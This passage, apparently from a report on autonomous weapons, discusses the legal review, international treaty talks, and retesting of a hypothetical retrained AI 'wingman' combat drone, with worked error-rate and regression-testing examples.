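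More staff would not solve every problem, because some obstacles come from how programs buy weapons. In December 2025 GAO found that test policies for the two purchasing routes that account for most weapons spending largely lacked the practices it recommends, such as involving testers early and asking users for feedback throughout. Officials in nearly half of the eight programs GAO examined had not consulted testers when they planned the purchase. Air Force testers said that getting data and models from the contractor had sometimes taken an extra year of negotiation.

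GAO made 13 recommendations. The Pentagon accepted seven in full and five in part, and the Navy rejected one about written agreements for continuing user feedback. By August 2026, the Pentagon and the services had addressed none of the 13, according to the Office of Senator Warren.

GAO examined weapons in general, but a year's delay in getting the models would be especially damaging for the wingman. Without the simulator and the frozen weights, testers could not look for abrupt changes in the policy's behaviour, choose live test points or calculate a pooled estimate. The program would need to write the testers' access into the development contract before the contractor trained the first policy.

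## Legal review of a learned weapon

The wingman's test results also go to military lawyers, who decide whether the armed forces can use it lawfully. A treaty requires most countries to make this check. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that extends the protections of the Geneva Conventions, has more than 170 parties. Under Article 36, a party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether using it would break international law "in some or all circumstances".

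Article 36 does not bind the United States, which signed the Protocol but never ratified it. The Pentagon has nevertheless required legal reviews under its own rules since 1974. The requirement now appears in two directives, 5000.01 on buying weapons and 2311.01 on the law of war. For a weapon that needs the senior review, Directive 3000.09 adds a preliminary legal review before formal development and a full one before fielding.

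### How a review proceeds

The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* (2015) gives American reviewers three questions:

1. Does a specific rule ban this type of weapon? A treaty bans lasers designed to blind people, for example.
2. Would it cause suffering that serves no military purpose? States banned weapons whose fragments X-rays cannot detect for this reason.
3. Is it indiscriminate by nature, so that nobody could aim it at a military target? The manual's example is the bomb-carrying balloons that Japan released in the Second World War, which came down wherever the wind took them.

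The program office sends the lawyers a description of the weapon, its intended use and its expected effects. A 2011 Air Force instruction, since replaced, also called for the tests, computer modelling and laboratory studies behind those expectations. The lawyers question engineers and sometimes doctors, then write an opinion. They can approve the weapon, reject it, or approve it with conditions, such as a ban on using it in populated areas. They judge it by its normal, expected use. According to the Red Cross's 1987 commentary on the Protocol, a state doesn't have to foresee every misuse, since a soldier can turn almost any weapon on civilians.

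The wingman would pass all three questions easily. Its missiles are of a type already in service, no treaty bans them, and they go where the aircraft aims them. A reviewer who asked only these questions could approve it in a page or two without examining how it chooses its targets.

### Rules written for the person who attacks

Lawyers who review a rifle don't ask whether it can tell a soldier from a farmer, because the person holding it has to do that. The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, contains separate rules for people who plan and carry out attacks. The wingman takes over part of their work:

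| Rule | What an attacker must do | Who or what does it for the wingman |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction | Attack only military targets | The recogniser labels the tracks and the policy chooses among them |
| Precautions | Do everything feasible to verify the target, and call off the attack if it turns out to be the wrong one | The commander before launch, then the policy |
| Proportionality | Hold back if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage | The commander, when choosing the area and time |

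The Pentagon's manual states that these rules impose obligations on people, not on weapons, so a commander cannot blame the software. But a commander can meet those obligations only with a fair idea of what the wingman will attack. The reviewer therefore has to ask whether a commander could use the weapon lawfully with the information available, which depends on test results.

The reward may already contain some of the legal judgement. In the earlier example, the penalty for hitting a non-hostile aircraft was 5 points, and the policy learned to fire even when there was a 12 percent chance that the target was not hostile. The engineer who set that penalty was deciding how much doubt is acceptable before an attack, quite possibly without consulting a lawyer. In 2023 the Pentagon revised its manual to require commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information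 indicates that they are military targets. The manual doesn't express this presumption as a probability, so the lawyers should ask to see the reward and the firing rule, and should help decide both.

Proportionality is even harder to hand over to a machine, because it involves weighing lives against military advantage. Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher, in *"Out of the Loop"* (2013), suggest that people could set a maximum level of civilian harm in advance and adjust it as the situation changes. For the wingman, this might mean forbidding any shot that would drop wreckage on a town. A monitor with a map could enforce that rule, but it could not determine whether a particular enemy bomber was dangerous enough to justify an exception.

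### What lawyers need from testers

Test reports on the wingman would probably give one error rate for all non-hostile aircraft. Lawyers need separate rates for friendly, civilian and medical aircraft, because the law treats them differently. Shooting down a friendly fighter would be a disaster, but it would not normally break the rule of distinction, which exists to protect civilians. Airliners are protected as civilian aircraft, and medical aircraft have special protection.

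An average can hide a serious problem with one of these groups. Suppose the recogniser labels 0.25 percent of airliners and 9 percent of helicopters as hostile. If the test set is 80 percent airliners and 20 percent helicopters, the overall rate is 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 9 = 2 percent. A lawyer who saw only that figure would have no particular reason to worry about rescue helicopters.

The report should also list the conditions in which the wingman is known to fail. If it sometimes attacks the wrong aircraft after two tracks cross, the lawyers can approve it on the condition that it does not fire for ten seconds after a crossing. Errors with a known cause are often easier to deal with legally than less frequent errors that nobody can explain, because the commander can avoid the cause.

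Lawyers also need to know how much the results can prove. A record of no wrongful shots in 60 live sorties is compatible with a true rate of nearly one in 20. Alan Backstrom, an engineer, and Ian Henderson, an Australian air force lawyer, argued in *New Capabilities in Warfare* (2012) that lawyers and engineers should start working together early in a review, partly because each needs to understand what the other is asking for.

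Evidence that the wingman is predictable is the hardest to supply. No rule of war mentions predictability, but lawyers from Utrecht University and the Asia Pacific Institute for Law and Security told the United Nations in September 2026 that it is "an implicit operational necessity", according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). They reasoned that nobody can take precautions or judge proportionality without foreseeing an attack's effects. They were answering some governments' argument that predictability is not a legal matter because no rule mentions it. The lawyers' argument seems right, and it gives those reviewing the wingman a reason to ask for the operators' scores from the paused engagements, which show how well the operators can foresee its attacks.

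### One error rate in two places

Suppose the recogniser labels 2 percent of non-hostile aircraft hostile wherever it flies, and catches 90 percent of hostile ones. The wingman meets four hostile aircraft on every mission. It flies some missions over the closed patch of sea from the earlier example, where a non-hostile aircraft strays into range on one mission in 100, and others near a city with 40 airliners, helicopters and light aircraft in range:

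| Per mission, on average | Closed patch of sea | Near a city |
|---|---|---|
| Non-hostile aircraft in range | 0.01 | 40 |
| Non-hostile aircraft labelled hostile | 0.0002 | 0.8 |
| Hostile aircraft labelled hostile | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Share of "hostile" labels that are wrong | 1 in 18,000 | 18% |

Over the sea, a commander could rely on the label with very little doubt. Near the city, nearly one in five aircraft labelled hostile would not be enemy aircraft. If enemy aircraft appeared on only one mission in ten, that share would rise to 69 percent. A commander who let the wingman fire on those labels alone would probably not have done everything feasible to verify the targets. Even if the target was correctly identified, falling wreckage could kill people on the ground.

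A reviewer would probably not reject the wingman on these figures, since it has at least one lawful use. It would be sensible to approve it on the condition that it fires only in areas with almost no civilian traffic. A commander must be able to check the condition before the mission, and a monitor must be able to enforce it during the mission. "Do not use where civilians may be present" is too vague to check or enforce.

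The law sets no threshold between the two cases, such as a maximum error rate of 1 percent. Whether a precaution is "feasible" depends on the time and information available, and whether civilian harm is "excessive" depends on the military advantage. The law also requires an attacker to choose the feasible means that will do the least harm to civilians. An error rate that is acceptable when no crewed fighter is available might therefore be unacceptable when one could do the same job with half as many mistakes.

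States can agree on numerical limits for weapons. A 1996 protocol on landmines requires that no more than one in 1,000 remotely delivered anti-personnel mines still work 120 days after soldiers lay them. Testers could check that by setting out about 3,000 mines and confirming that none still worked after that time. A government can also set a limit on its own. In 2008 the Pentagon decided that after 2018 it would use only cluster munitions that left no more than 1 percent of their bomblets unexploded, but it dropped the deadline in 2017. Both limits apply to mechanisms that either work or don't, and that fail at roughly the same rate in any field. The wingman's rate of wrongful shots depends on who else is in the sky, so a single limit would be too strict over the sea or too lenient near the city.

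### Whether reviews are enough

Some lawyers think the existing review procedure is adequate. Schmitt and Thurnher, both at the US Naval War College, argue that autonomous weapons are not unlawful in themselves and that the ordinary rules on attacks already govern how commanders use them. In *Adapting the Law of Armed Conflict to Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2014), Kenneth Anderson, Matthew Waxman and Daniel Reisner, a former head of the Israeli military's international law department, favour adapting existing law step by step. They want legal review to begin during the weapon's design and continue as the technology develops.

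Starting the review early would let lawyers object to the wingman's 5-point penalty before developers had spent months training with it. Repeating the review helps only if the lawyers receive new test evidence each time, because the developers will have retrained the policy since the last review.

In *The Utility of Weapons Reviews in Addressing Concerns Raised by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2023), Damian Copeland, Rain Liivoja and Lauren Sanders argue that if a weapon performs a task the law regulates, reviewers must also examine how it performs that task. For the wingman, reviewers would ask for tests of each rule in the table above. These might include 1,000 simulated engagements with medical aircraft present, or 1,000 in which a target's label changes just before launch.

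In *Article 36 Reviews* (2017), Vincent Boulanin and Maaike Verbruggen of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) recommend starting reviews early, giving military lawyers technical training and teaching engineers some law. Without these modest steps, a legal office could receive results from a million simulated engagements and have nobody able to judge the quality of the simulator.

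The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) doesn't think that better reviews would be enough, and its 2021 position called for new binding rules. These would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, and those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. For other autonomous weapons, they would limit the types of target and the area, duration and scale of use. In August 2026, days before the last round of expert talks, the ICRC (2026) published a working paper on what such a treaty should contain.

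Each state reviews its own weapons, usually in secret, and applies words like "feasible" as it sees fit, which is one reason to want a treaty. Boulanin and two SIPRI colleagues, Laura Bruun and Netta Goussac, concluded in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2021) that existing law limits these weapons, but that states need to clarify what it requires of the people who use them. Two careful reviewers with the same test results could therefore disagree about whether the same wingman is lawful.

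Copeland and his colleagues give the best account of what a review of a learned policy should examine, but they don't say how good the results must be. A treaty could settle part of that. If it banned unpredictable weapons, testers would still have to work out how much predictability is enough. The Red Cross's limits on area, duration and number of attacks would be far easier to apply, because a simple monitor on the wingman can measure all three.

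### What states publish

Few governments reveal how they review weapons, and fewer reveal the results. Britain published *UK Weapon Reviews* in 2016, and Australia described its process in a 2018 paper for the United Nations talks. The US Army sets out its procedure in a public regulation, AR 27-53. SIPRI's *Compendium on Article 36 Reviews* (2017) covers a small group of mostly Western states, including Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and Switzerland.

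Ukraine's delegate pointed out in the September talks that some parties to the Protocol have no review procedure despite their duty to review weapons, while some states outside it have developed effective reviews. Completed reviews rarely become public. *The Army Lawyer* printed the American review of a combat shotgun in 1997, but a shotgun raises none of the problems of the wingman. A lawyer reviewing a learned weapon today would find published checklists but no published example of how much test evidence another reviewer considered sufficient.

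### The United Nations talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty that includes the landmine protocol. It has 128 parties and works by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts chaired by the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch tried to agree on "elements" that a future agreement might contain.

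*Rolling text* (2025), the GGE on LAWS's December 2025 draft, said that states "should" conduct legal reviews, review any modification that significantly affects how a weapon selects and engages targets, and run tests that include "realistic simulations". The draft would also have prohibited the use of a weapon whose effects in an attack nobody could anticipate and limit. Another provision, which the wingman would satisfy because its weights are frozen, was meant to stop a weapon from significantly changing its own mission through real-time machine learning.

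Campaigners thought the draft was too weak. In its *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026), Human Rights Watch objected that the chair had removed a requirement for effects to be "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable". It also wanted to delete wording that described the measures on reviews and testing as "in addition to" states' legal obligations, because many states are already legally required to conduct reviews. Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026) asked for the same deletion.

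By September the requirement for predictability was back in the draft, and delegates spent much of their last week on the details. Two of the disputes matter for a learned weapon:

- **Simulation.** Australia, Mexico and Ukraine wanted tests to use "realistic" simulations. Britain proposed requiring simulations only "when necessary", because other evidence might be enough. The lawyers from Utrecht and the Asia Pacific Institute suggested testing in "representative and anticipated" environments. Their wording suits the wingman best, since a simulator can be realistic on average and still be wrong in the few situations that the policy has learned to seek out.
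- **Predictability.** Britain, France, Australia, Singapore and Japan wanted to require only "sufficient" or "adequate" predictability. Britain's delegate noted that "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable" are technical terms with no distinct legal meaning. The qualifier is reasonable, because no weapon is perfectly predictable, but it leaves the standard for each state to set.

The Utrecht lawyers also proposed that states keep operational logs detailed enough to reconstruct how a weapon behaved. Keeping these logs for the wingman would take little effort and would give later reviewers evidence from real missions.

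The chair's redraft the next day adopted Britain's preferred word, "material", for changes that call for another review. According to the United Nations transcript, he also removed a paragraph on making and acquiring weapons that cannot be used lawfully. According to another UN transcript, Chile complained that explainability no longer had the same standing as predictability, reliability and traceability.

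The group adopted its report on 4 September 2026. The report describes an autonomous weapon by what a combination of weapons and components is capable of doing. A few hours before the adoption, the chair said that a system's purpose and primary function do not matter, according to the United Nations transcript of that session. Under Directive 3000.09, by contrast, the classification depends on how the armed forces intend to use the weapon. The wingman whose pilot picks every target is exempt from the directive's senior review, but the wingman could arguably count as autonomous under the report if changing one software setting would let the policy choose targets.

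The description may also widen legal reviews. In EJIL:Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the legal scholar Aurel Sari argues that a sensor or analysis program could count as part of a weapon merely because it may feed into an attack, and might then need review under Article 36. Sari doubts that states clearly intended this. A wider review would be useful if the wingman's recogniser ran on another aircraft, because lawyers who reviewed only the wingman would miss the component most likely to cause an unlawful attack.

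The report creates no new duty to review or test. The text on legal reviews changed from "should" in the December draft to "must" in the later version, but Turkey, which is not a party to the Protocol, put on record that "must" refers only to obligations a state already has. Turkey added that nothing in the report should require states to share source code or training data. The United States could read it the same way. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, in den Bosch presented the report a week later and said its measures to reduce risk rest on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. Austria regretted that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights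 Watch found the text incomplete but sufficient to begin negotiating a treaty.

Those negotiations did not begin. The treaty's parties met in Geneva in November to decide what to do next, and a clear majority at first backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the parties cut back the text during the final night. Russia would not accept the word "negotiate" or a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions". At about half past three on the morning of 21 November, the parties replaced "negotiate" with "elaborate" and removed the reference. They agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" but left its legal status open. Løvold, who supports a treaty, blames both Russia and the United States. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*,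 also reports that diplomats could not agree on a mandate for a binding ban.

Russia says that existing law already covers these weapons and that each state should decide how to keep them under human control. Supporters of a treaty may now negotiate one elsewhere, as states did to ban anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. Such a treaty would bind only the states that joined it, and the United States joined neither of those bans.

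## Retesting after the policy is retrained

The testers, lawyers and senior officials who approve the wingman rely on tests of one set of weights. Once an enemy adapts, the developers will want to retrain the policy, and the new weights will make it a different policy. Somebody then has to decide how much of the old test evidence still applies.

### What an approval covers

If the wingman's weights stay frozen in service, every aircraft in the fleet runs the policy that the testers flew. But an aircraft's behaviour also depends on the rest of its system, so the test results carry over only if that stays the same too. If engineers retrain the recogniser to identify a new enemy drone, for example, it will make different mistakes, and the policy learned its tactics around the old ones. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley et al., 2015) calls this problem "Changing Anything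 Changes Everything". The approval should therefore cover one fixed combination of weights, recogniser, tracker, monitor and onboard computer.

Developers may instead retrain the policy on the ground and load new weights between missions. Each load creates a new version, but evaluators at least have a chance to test it before the next mission.

A policy that keeps learning in flight can't be retested before each change takes effect. If 50 wingmen each adjusted their own weights, they would be running 50 different policies after one sortie, and a test of 299 engagements would sample 299 slightly different policies. An enemy could also exploit the learning, for example by feinting from one direction until the wingmen learned to ignore attacks from there. A program could get most of the benefit of learning in flight by letting a spare copy of the policy learn without controlling anything, then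 testing that copy on the ground before anyone loads it for use.

### What the rules leave open

Directive 3000.09 requires tests after any change, and the Department of Defense tells testers to use the best methods it has for them, with simulation and other automated tools whenever feasible. Modified weapons also need a legal review. Commanders must use a weapon in ways consistent with its testing and certification, which supports tying the approval to the version that the testers flew.

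The directive does not specify whether new weights count as a new algorithm. Program managers in a hurry could therefore call the retrained wingman an update and skip another senior review, even though a cautious reviewer could require one.

The Department of Defense's Manual 5000.101, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), requires test plans to state when, how and how often developers train a model, which regression tests follow, and how any change in performance relates to earlier tests. Regression tests repeat earlier tests to check that what worked before still works. Testers must also consider the effects of compressing or converting a model to run on different hardware. The program manager must write down the criteria that will trigger new operational testing after fielding, but the manual does not supply any.

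The manual excludes reinforcement learning, so these duties apply to the wingman's recogniser but not to its policy. A program would be wise to follow them for both.

The White House memorandum of June 2026 requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can materially modify an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. The wingman's manufacturer therefore could not send new weights to the fleet on its own. The rule does not specify what evidence the government should ask for before it approves a change.

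### Why testers cannot retest only the changed part

When engineers edit hand-written software, they can trace which functions use the edited code. If someone corrects the fuel calculation and the missile code never uses it, testers can reasonably concentrate on fuel. In a neural network, nearly every weight contributes to nearly every output, so after retraining, testers can't assume that any of the policy's behavior is unchanged and skip testing it.

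A very simple policy shows how a correction spreads. Suppose the policy multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and fires if the total is positive. The developers want a higher total in situation A, so a training step adds a small multiple $\eta$ of A's inputs to the weights. The total in any other situation B then changes by

$$\Delta s_B = \eta\,(x_A \cdot x_B),$$

where $x_A$ and $x_B$ are the two lists of inputs, and the dot means multiplying them item by item and adding the products. Take $x_A = (1, 2, 0)$, $x_B = (0, 1, 3)$ and $\eta = 0.1$. The total in A rises by 0.5, as intended, and the total in B rises by 0.2. If B's total was −0.1, it is now +0.1, and the wingman fires in a situation where it used to hold, although nobody trained it on B. In a deep network the calculation is more complicated, but situations affect each other in the same way, and retraining may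 involve millions of steps.

In *Positive-Congruent Training* (2021), Sijie Yan and colleagues studied "negative flips" in image classifiers, where a new model gets an image wrong that the old one got right. This can happen even if the new model makes fewer mistakes overall. The researchers reduced these flips by training the new model to stay close to the old one, particularly on images the old one had classified correctly. Developers could similarly penalise the new wingman policy for departing from the old one's actions, but a strong penalty would also preserve some of the old policy's mistakes.

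Developers could instead leave the old weights unchanged. If the wingman has trouble with jamming, they could train a second network for jamming and add a switch that selects it. Lockheed Martin's simulated dogfighter already chose among three policies in this way. Until the switch selects the new network, the wingman behaves exactly as before, so testers can concentrate on engagements with jamming. They would still have to check that the switch operates at the right time, and that the old policy works in whatever situation the new one leaves the wingman in.

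### Comparing the old version with the new one

Suppose testers run both versions of the wingman through the same 1,000 simulated scenarios, and each wins 900. A report that gave only the averages would show no change. Pairing the results scenario by scenario gives a different picture:

| | New version wins | New version loses |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version wins** | 840 | 60 |
| **Old version loses** | 60 | 40 |

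The new version loses 60 fights that the old one won and wins 60 that the old one lost, so the total is unchanged. How much this matters depends on whether the new losses share a cause. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 scenarios involve late messages from the crewed fighter. The old version won 48 of those and the new one wins 8, so late messages account for 40 of the 60 new losses. If an enemy then jammed the radio link so that messages were late in half of all engagements, the old version would win about 93 percent and the new one about 55 percent.

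Some of the 60 losses may be due to chance. If the wingman had a 90 percent chance of winning every scenario, and the simulator drew fresh sensor noise each time, a second run of the same version would lose about 90 scenarios that the first had won. Testers should therefore replay identical noise for both versions. Even then, a tiny change in the weights can reverse the result of a close fight, so they should also rerun each of the 60 scenarios many times with new noise. At 200 runs per version, that makes 24,000 engagements, which take 24 seconds in the training simulator. A drop in a scenario's win rate from 95 to 20 percent is a real regression, while a drop from 52 to 48 is probably not. Testers should exclude the original run from these rates because they picked scenarios that the old version had won in that run.

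Testers should also compare which targets each version chose, how many missiles it fired and how often the monitor intervened, because two versions can win the same fight by attacking different aircraft.

*Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, showed that an update that makes an AI system more accurate can still reduce the performance of the people who use it, if it introduces errors where they had learned to trust the system. For example, a pilot who expects the wingman to break left after a shot, as it always has, may be in danger if the retrained version breaks right. Testers should repeat the paused-engagement test with operators who are used to the old version.

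### A workable retest

A program could put each new version of the wingman through these steps:

1. Run it through a fixed library of scenarios, with simulated opponents that react to it.
2. Run it through further scenarios that the developers have never seen.
3. Pair its results with the old version's, and investigate any cluster of new losses.
4. Reject it automatically if it breaks a hard limit, such as the firing rule, with the runtime monitor switched off.
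5. Train new opponents against the new weights.
6. Fly a sample of new live trials.
7. Keep the old version ready to reload.

Testers should add every accident, near miss and test failure to the library, so that they notice if a fault the developers have fixed returns. They should also replace the withheld scenarios regularly, for the same reason that the recogniser's independent test set needs replacing.

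Frequent retraining also gives a bad policy more chances to pass. Suppose a test passes an unacceptable version 5 percent of the time. If the developers submit 20 such versions and the results are independent, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one will pass. The test agency should record every submission, including the failures, and ask for more evidence as the number of submissions grows.

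Automatically rejecting any new version that breaks the firing rule, even once, prevents an argument about each violation when everyone is in a hurry. This may exclude a version that is better in every other respect, but developers can train another fairly cheaply. Passing is weaker evidence than failing, because a rare violation may not occur during testing.

Live trials are the slowest part of retesting, but some of the old version's flights can still be used. Engineers can feed the recorded inputs from those flights into the new version and check whether it gives the same commands. Up to the first different command, the flight would have gone the same way, so the recording is evidence about both versions. After that, it no longer shows what would have happened with the new version. In practice, small differences in steering will appear almost immediately, so engineers would have to choose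 a tolerance and accept an approximate result. If the new version would have decided differently about shooting on 12 of 60 sorties, those 12 are the ones to fly again first.

Going back to the old policy can be difficult. If engineers have updated the radar since then, the old policy may receive inputs it was never trained on. The enemy may also have learned how to beat it, which could be why the program replaced it. A fallback is only useful if testers keep checking that it works with the current aircraft. The program should also decide beforehand who can order the switch.

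### Watching the weapon in service

Testing before each release cannot reveal later changes. The directive makes the armed service that owns the weapon, together with the Pentagon's engineering and testing offices, responsible for monitoring whether changes in the weapon's design or surroundings call for more tests. The manual adds "timely detection of data drift", which means noticing promptly when the data a system receives no longer resemble earlier data.

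Checking each reading separately is not enough. Suppose that in training, fast opponents nearly always flew high, so that speed and altitude had a correlation of $\rho = 0.9$. Let $z_1$ and $z_2$ measure how far an opponent's speed and altitude are from their averages, in standard deviations (a measure of the usual spread). A standard measure of how unusual the pair is, the Mahalanobis distance $D$, is

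$$D^2 = \frac{z_1^2 - 2\rho z_1 z_2 + z_2^2}{1-\rho^2}.$$

An opponent two standard deviations faster and higher than average has a distance of about 2.1, which is unremarkable. An opponent that is just as fast but two standard deviations lower than average has a distance of about 8.9. Each reading is within the normal range, but the combination is probably new to the policy.

When the distance exceeds a threshold, the wingman could hold fire or leave the choice of target to the pilot. An enemy who discovered this could fly oddly to keep the wingman from shooting, so the program would have to account for this when setting the threshold.

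This detector misses a new tactic if each moment of it looks ordinary, as when an enemy retreats to lure the wingman forward. Comparing results with the simulator's predictions may catch it. If the simulator predicts that 70 percent of shots will hit, 20 shots should produce about 14 hits, and there is less than a 2 percent chance of nine or fewer if the prediction is right. Since real shots are rare, a squadron would learn faster from practice engagements with simulated missiles.

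All this depends on good records. If the wingman's computer stored 200 four-byte numbers for each of its ten decisions a second, an hour's flight would take up about 29 megabytes, so storage is no obstacle. The same records could supply the incident repository in the Senate's bill.

The program would also need to agree on triggers for new tests before anyone has a reason to argue about them:

| What happens | Sensible response |
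|---|---|
| Developers retrain the policy | The full retest |
| Developers change the simulator or the reward | The full retest, plus a new comparison of the simulator with reality |
| Engineers update the radar or recogniser | The scenario library and some live flights, even though the policy's weights are the same |
| The wingman moves to a new region or meets a new enemy tactic | Tests in those conditions, with tighter limits until they finish |
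| The monitor steps in much more often, or hits fall well below predictions | An investigation, with a pilot choosing targets in the meantime |

### How civil regulators handle changes

Medical regulators have gone furthest in approving changes in advance. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) finalised guidance on "predetermined change control plans" for AI-enabled devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. In the plan, a manufacturer describes each change it intends to make, how it will collect data, retrain the model, and test and release the update, and what could go wrong. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, provided they pass the agreed tests. Other significant changes still need a new application.

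Civil aviation is more cautious. Under American regulations, a change to an aircraft's design is minor only if it has "no appreciable effect" on characteristics such as strength, reliability or the way the aircraft operates. A developer would struggle to show this for a retrained flight policy without repeating most of the tests. The Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) separates systems that have finished learning from those that learn in operation. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance covered only systems whose learning ends before approval, and left reinforcement learning for later. The agency consulted on more formal specifications for trustworthy AI from November 2025 into 2026.

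The FDA's approach could fill part of the gap in Directive 3000.09. A modified weapon needs another senior review only if it falls outside what was approved, so senior officials could approve a plan for changes along with the first version. For the wingman, the plan might allow retraining with new data on two named enemy missiles, as long as the reward, types of target and operating envelope stayed the same. Adding new types of target would require another senior review.

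Many AI-enabled medical devices are easier to retest than the wingman's policy because they interpret images, and tumours don't adapt to defeat the software. A manufacturer can check a new version against stored scans with known answers. Testers need to run the wingman's policy against opponents that react to it and look for weaknesses that the retraining introduced. A plan for a weapon would therefore need an expiry date and new adversarial testing after each retraining, which the FDA's model does not provide.

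### Changing software in wartime

The war in Ukraine is the main argument for moving faster. Dave Tremper, then the Pentagon's director of electronic warfare, told a conference in April 2022 that Starlink, the satellite internet service, had fixed its software by the day after reports that Russia was jamming it. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told a House subcommittee in March 2024 that the guided artillery shell Excalibur was about 70 percent effective when Ukraine first used it, but 6 percent effective six weeks later, after Russia had adapted its jamming.

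CSIS warns that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture", because Russia is fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine and learning from every engagement. CSIS acknowledges elsewhere in the same paper that nobody has yet fielded a drone that is autonomous from end to end, though Russia has come closest. The point about learning still holds, because an air force that takes a year to approve each change will always be fighting with an outdated policy.

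Few public figures exist for how long it takes to retest a learned weapon, but a rough estimate for the wingman is possible:

| Step | Approximate time |
|---|---|
| One million simulated engagements | 17 minutes |
| Training new opponents | 1 week (assumed) |
| 64 trials in a simulator with human pilots, at the F-35's pace | 3 weeks |
| 60 live sorties, at ten a week | 6 weeks |

These steps take about ten weeks when done one after another, not counting legal or senior review. If the enemy adapts every six weeks, the wingman's new tactics would be out of date before the test ended.

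The Ukrainian examples do not show that a weapon's target selection must be updated within days. Starlink's engineers restored a radio link, and a bad fix would have meant losing the link again. Excalibur's problem was jamming, which made shells miss the targets that soldiers had chosen. A faulty change to the wingman's target selection could kill the crew of a friendly aircraft, and the fault might go unnoticed until the wingman fired. The X-62A team could change its software overnight largely because safety pilots and automatic trips protected every flight, and because its weapons were simulated.

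A program could release new weights quickly while restoring the wingman's permissions gradually. After a few days of simulation and a handful of flights, the new version could go into service with a pilot choosing every target and the monitor enforcing the same limits on separation and area as before. The squadron would then get the improved manoeuvres almost immediately. As under task-based certification, testers would check the policy's recorded choices and complete the live trials before letting it choose targets itself. CSIS suggests gathering experience in American training and exercises, which could also supply the records of the policy's choices.

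This compromise fails if the enemy is jamming the radio link to the pilot. The commander would then have to choose between an old version that has passed its tests but may lose, a new one that has passed only some, and crewed aircraft. Using the new version could be reasonable in a desperate defence over open sea, but it would be much harder to justify over a busy coast, where an untested targeting decision could endanger airliners and allied aircraft. Gallego (2026) has asked Hegseth what would mitigate the risks if a revised directive "compresses" testing. For retrained weapons, one safeguard could be a rule that any version with incomplete tests flies with fewer permissions, and that these lapse if the missing tests are not completed by a fixed date.
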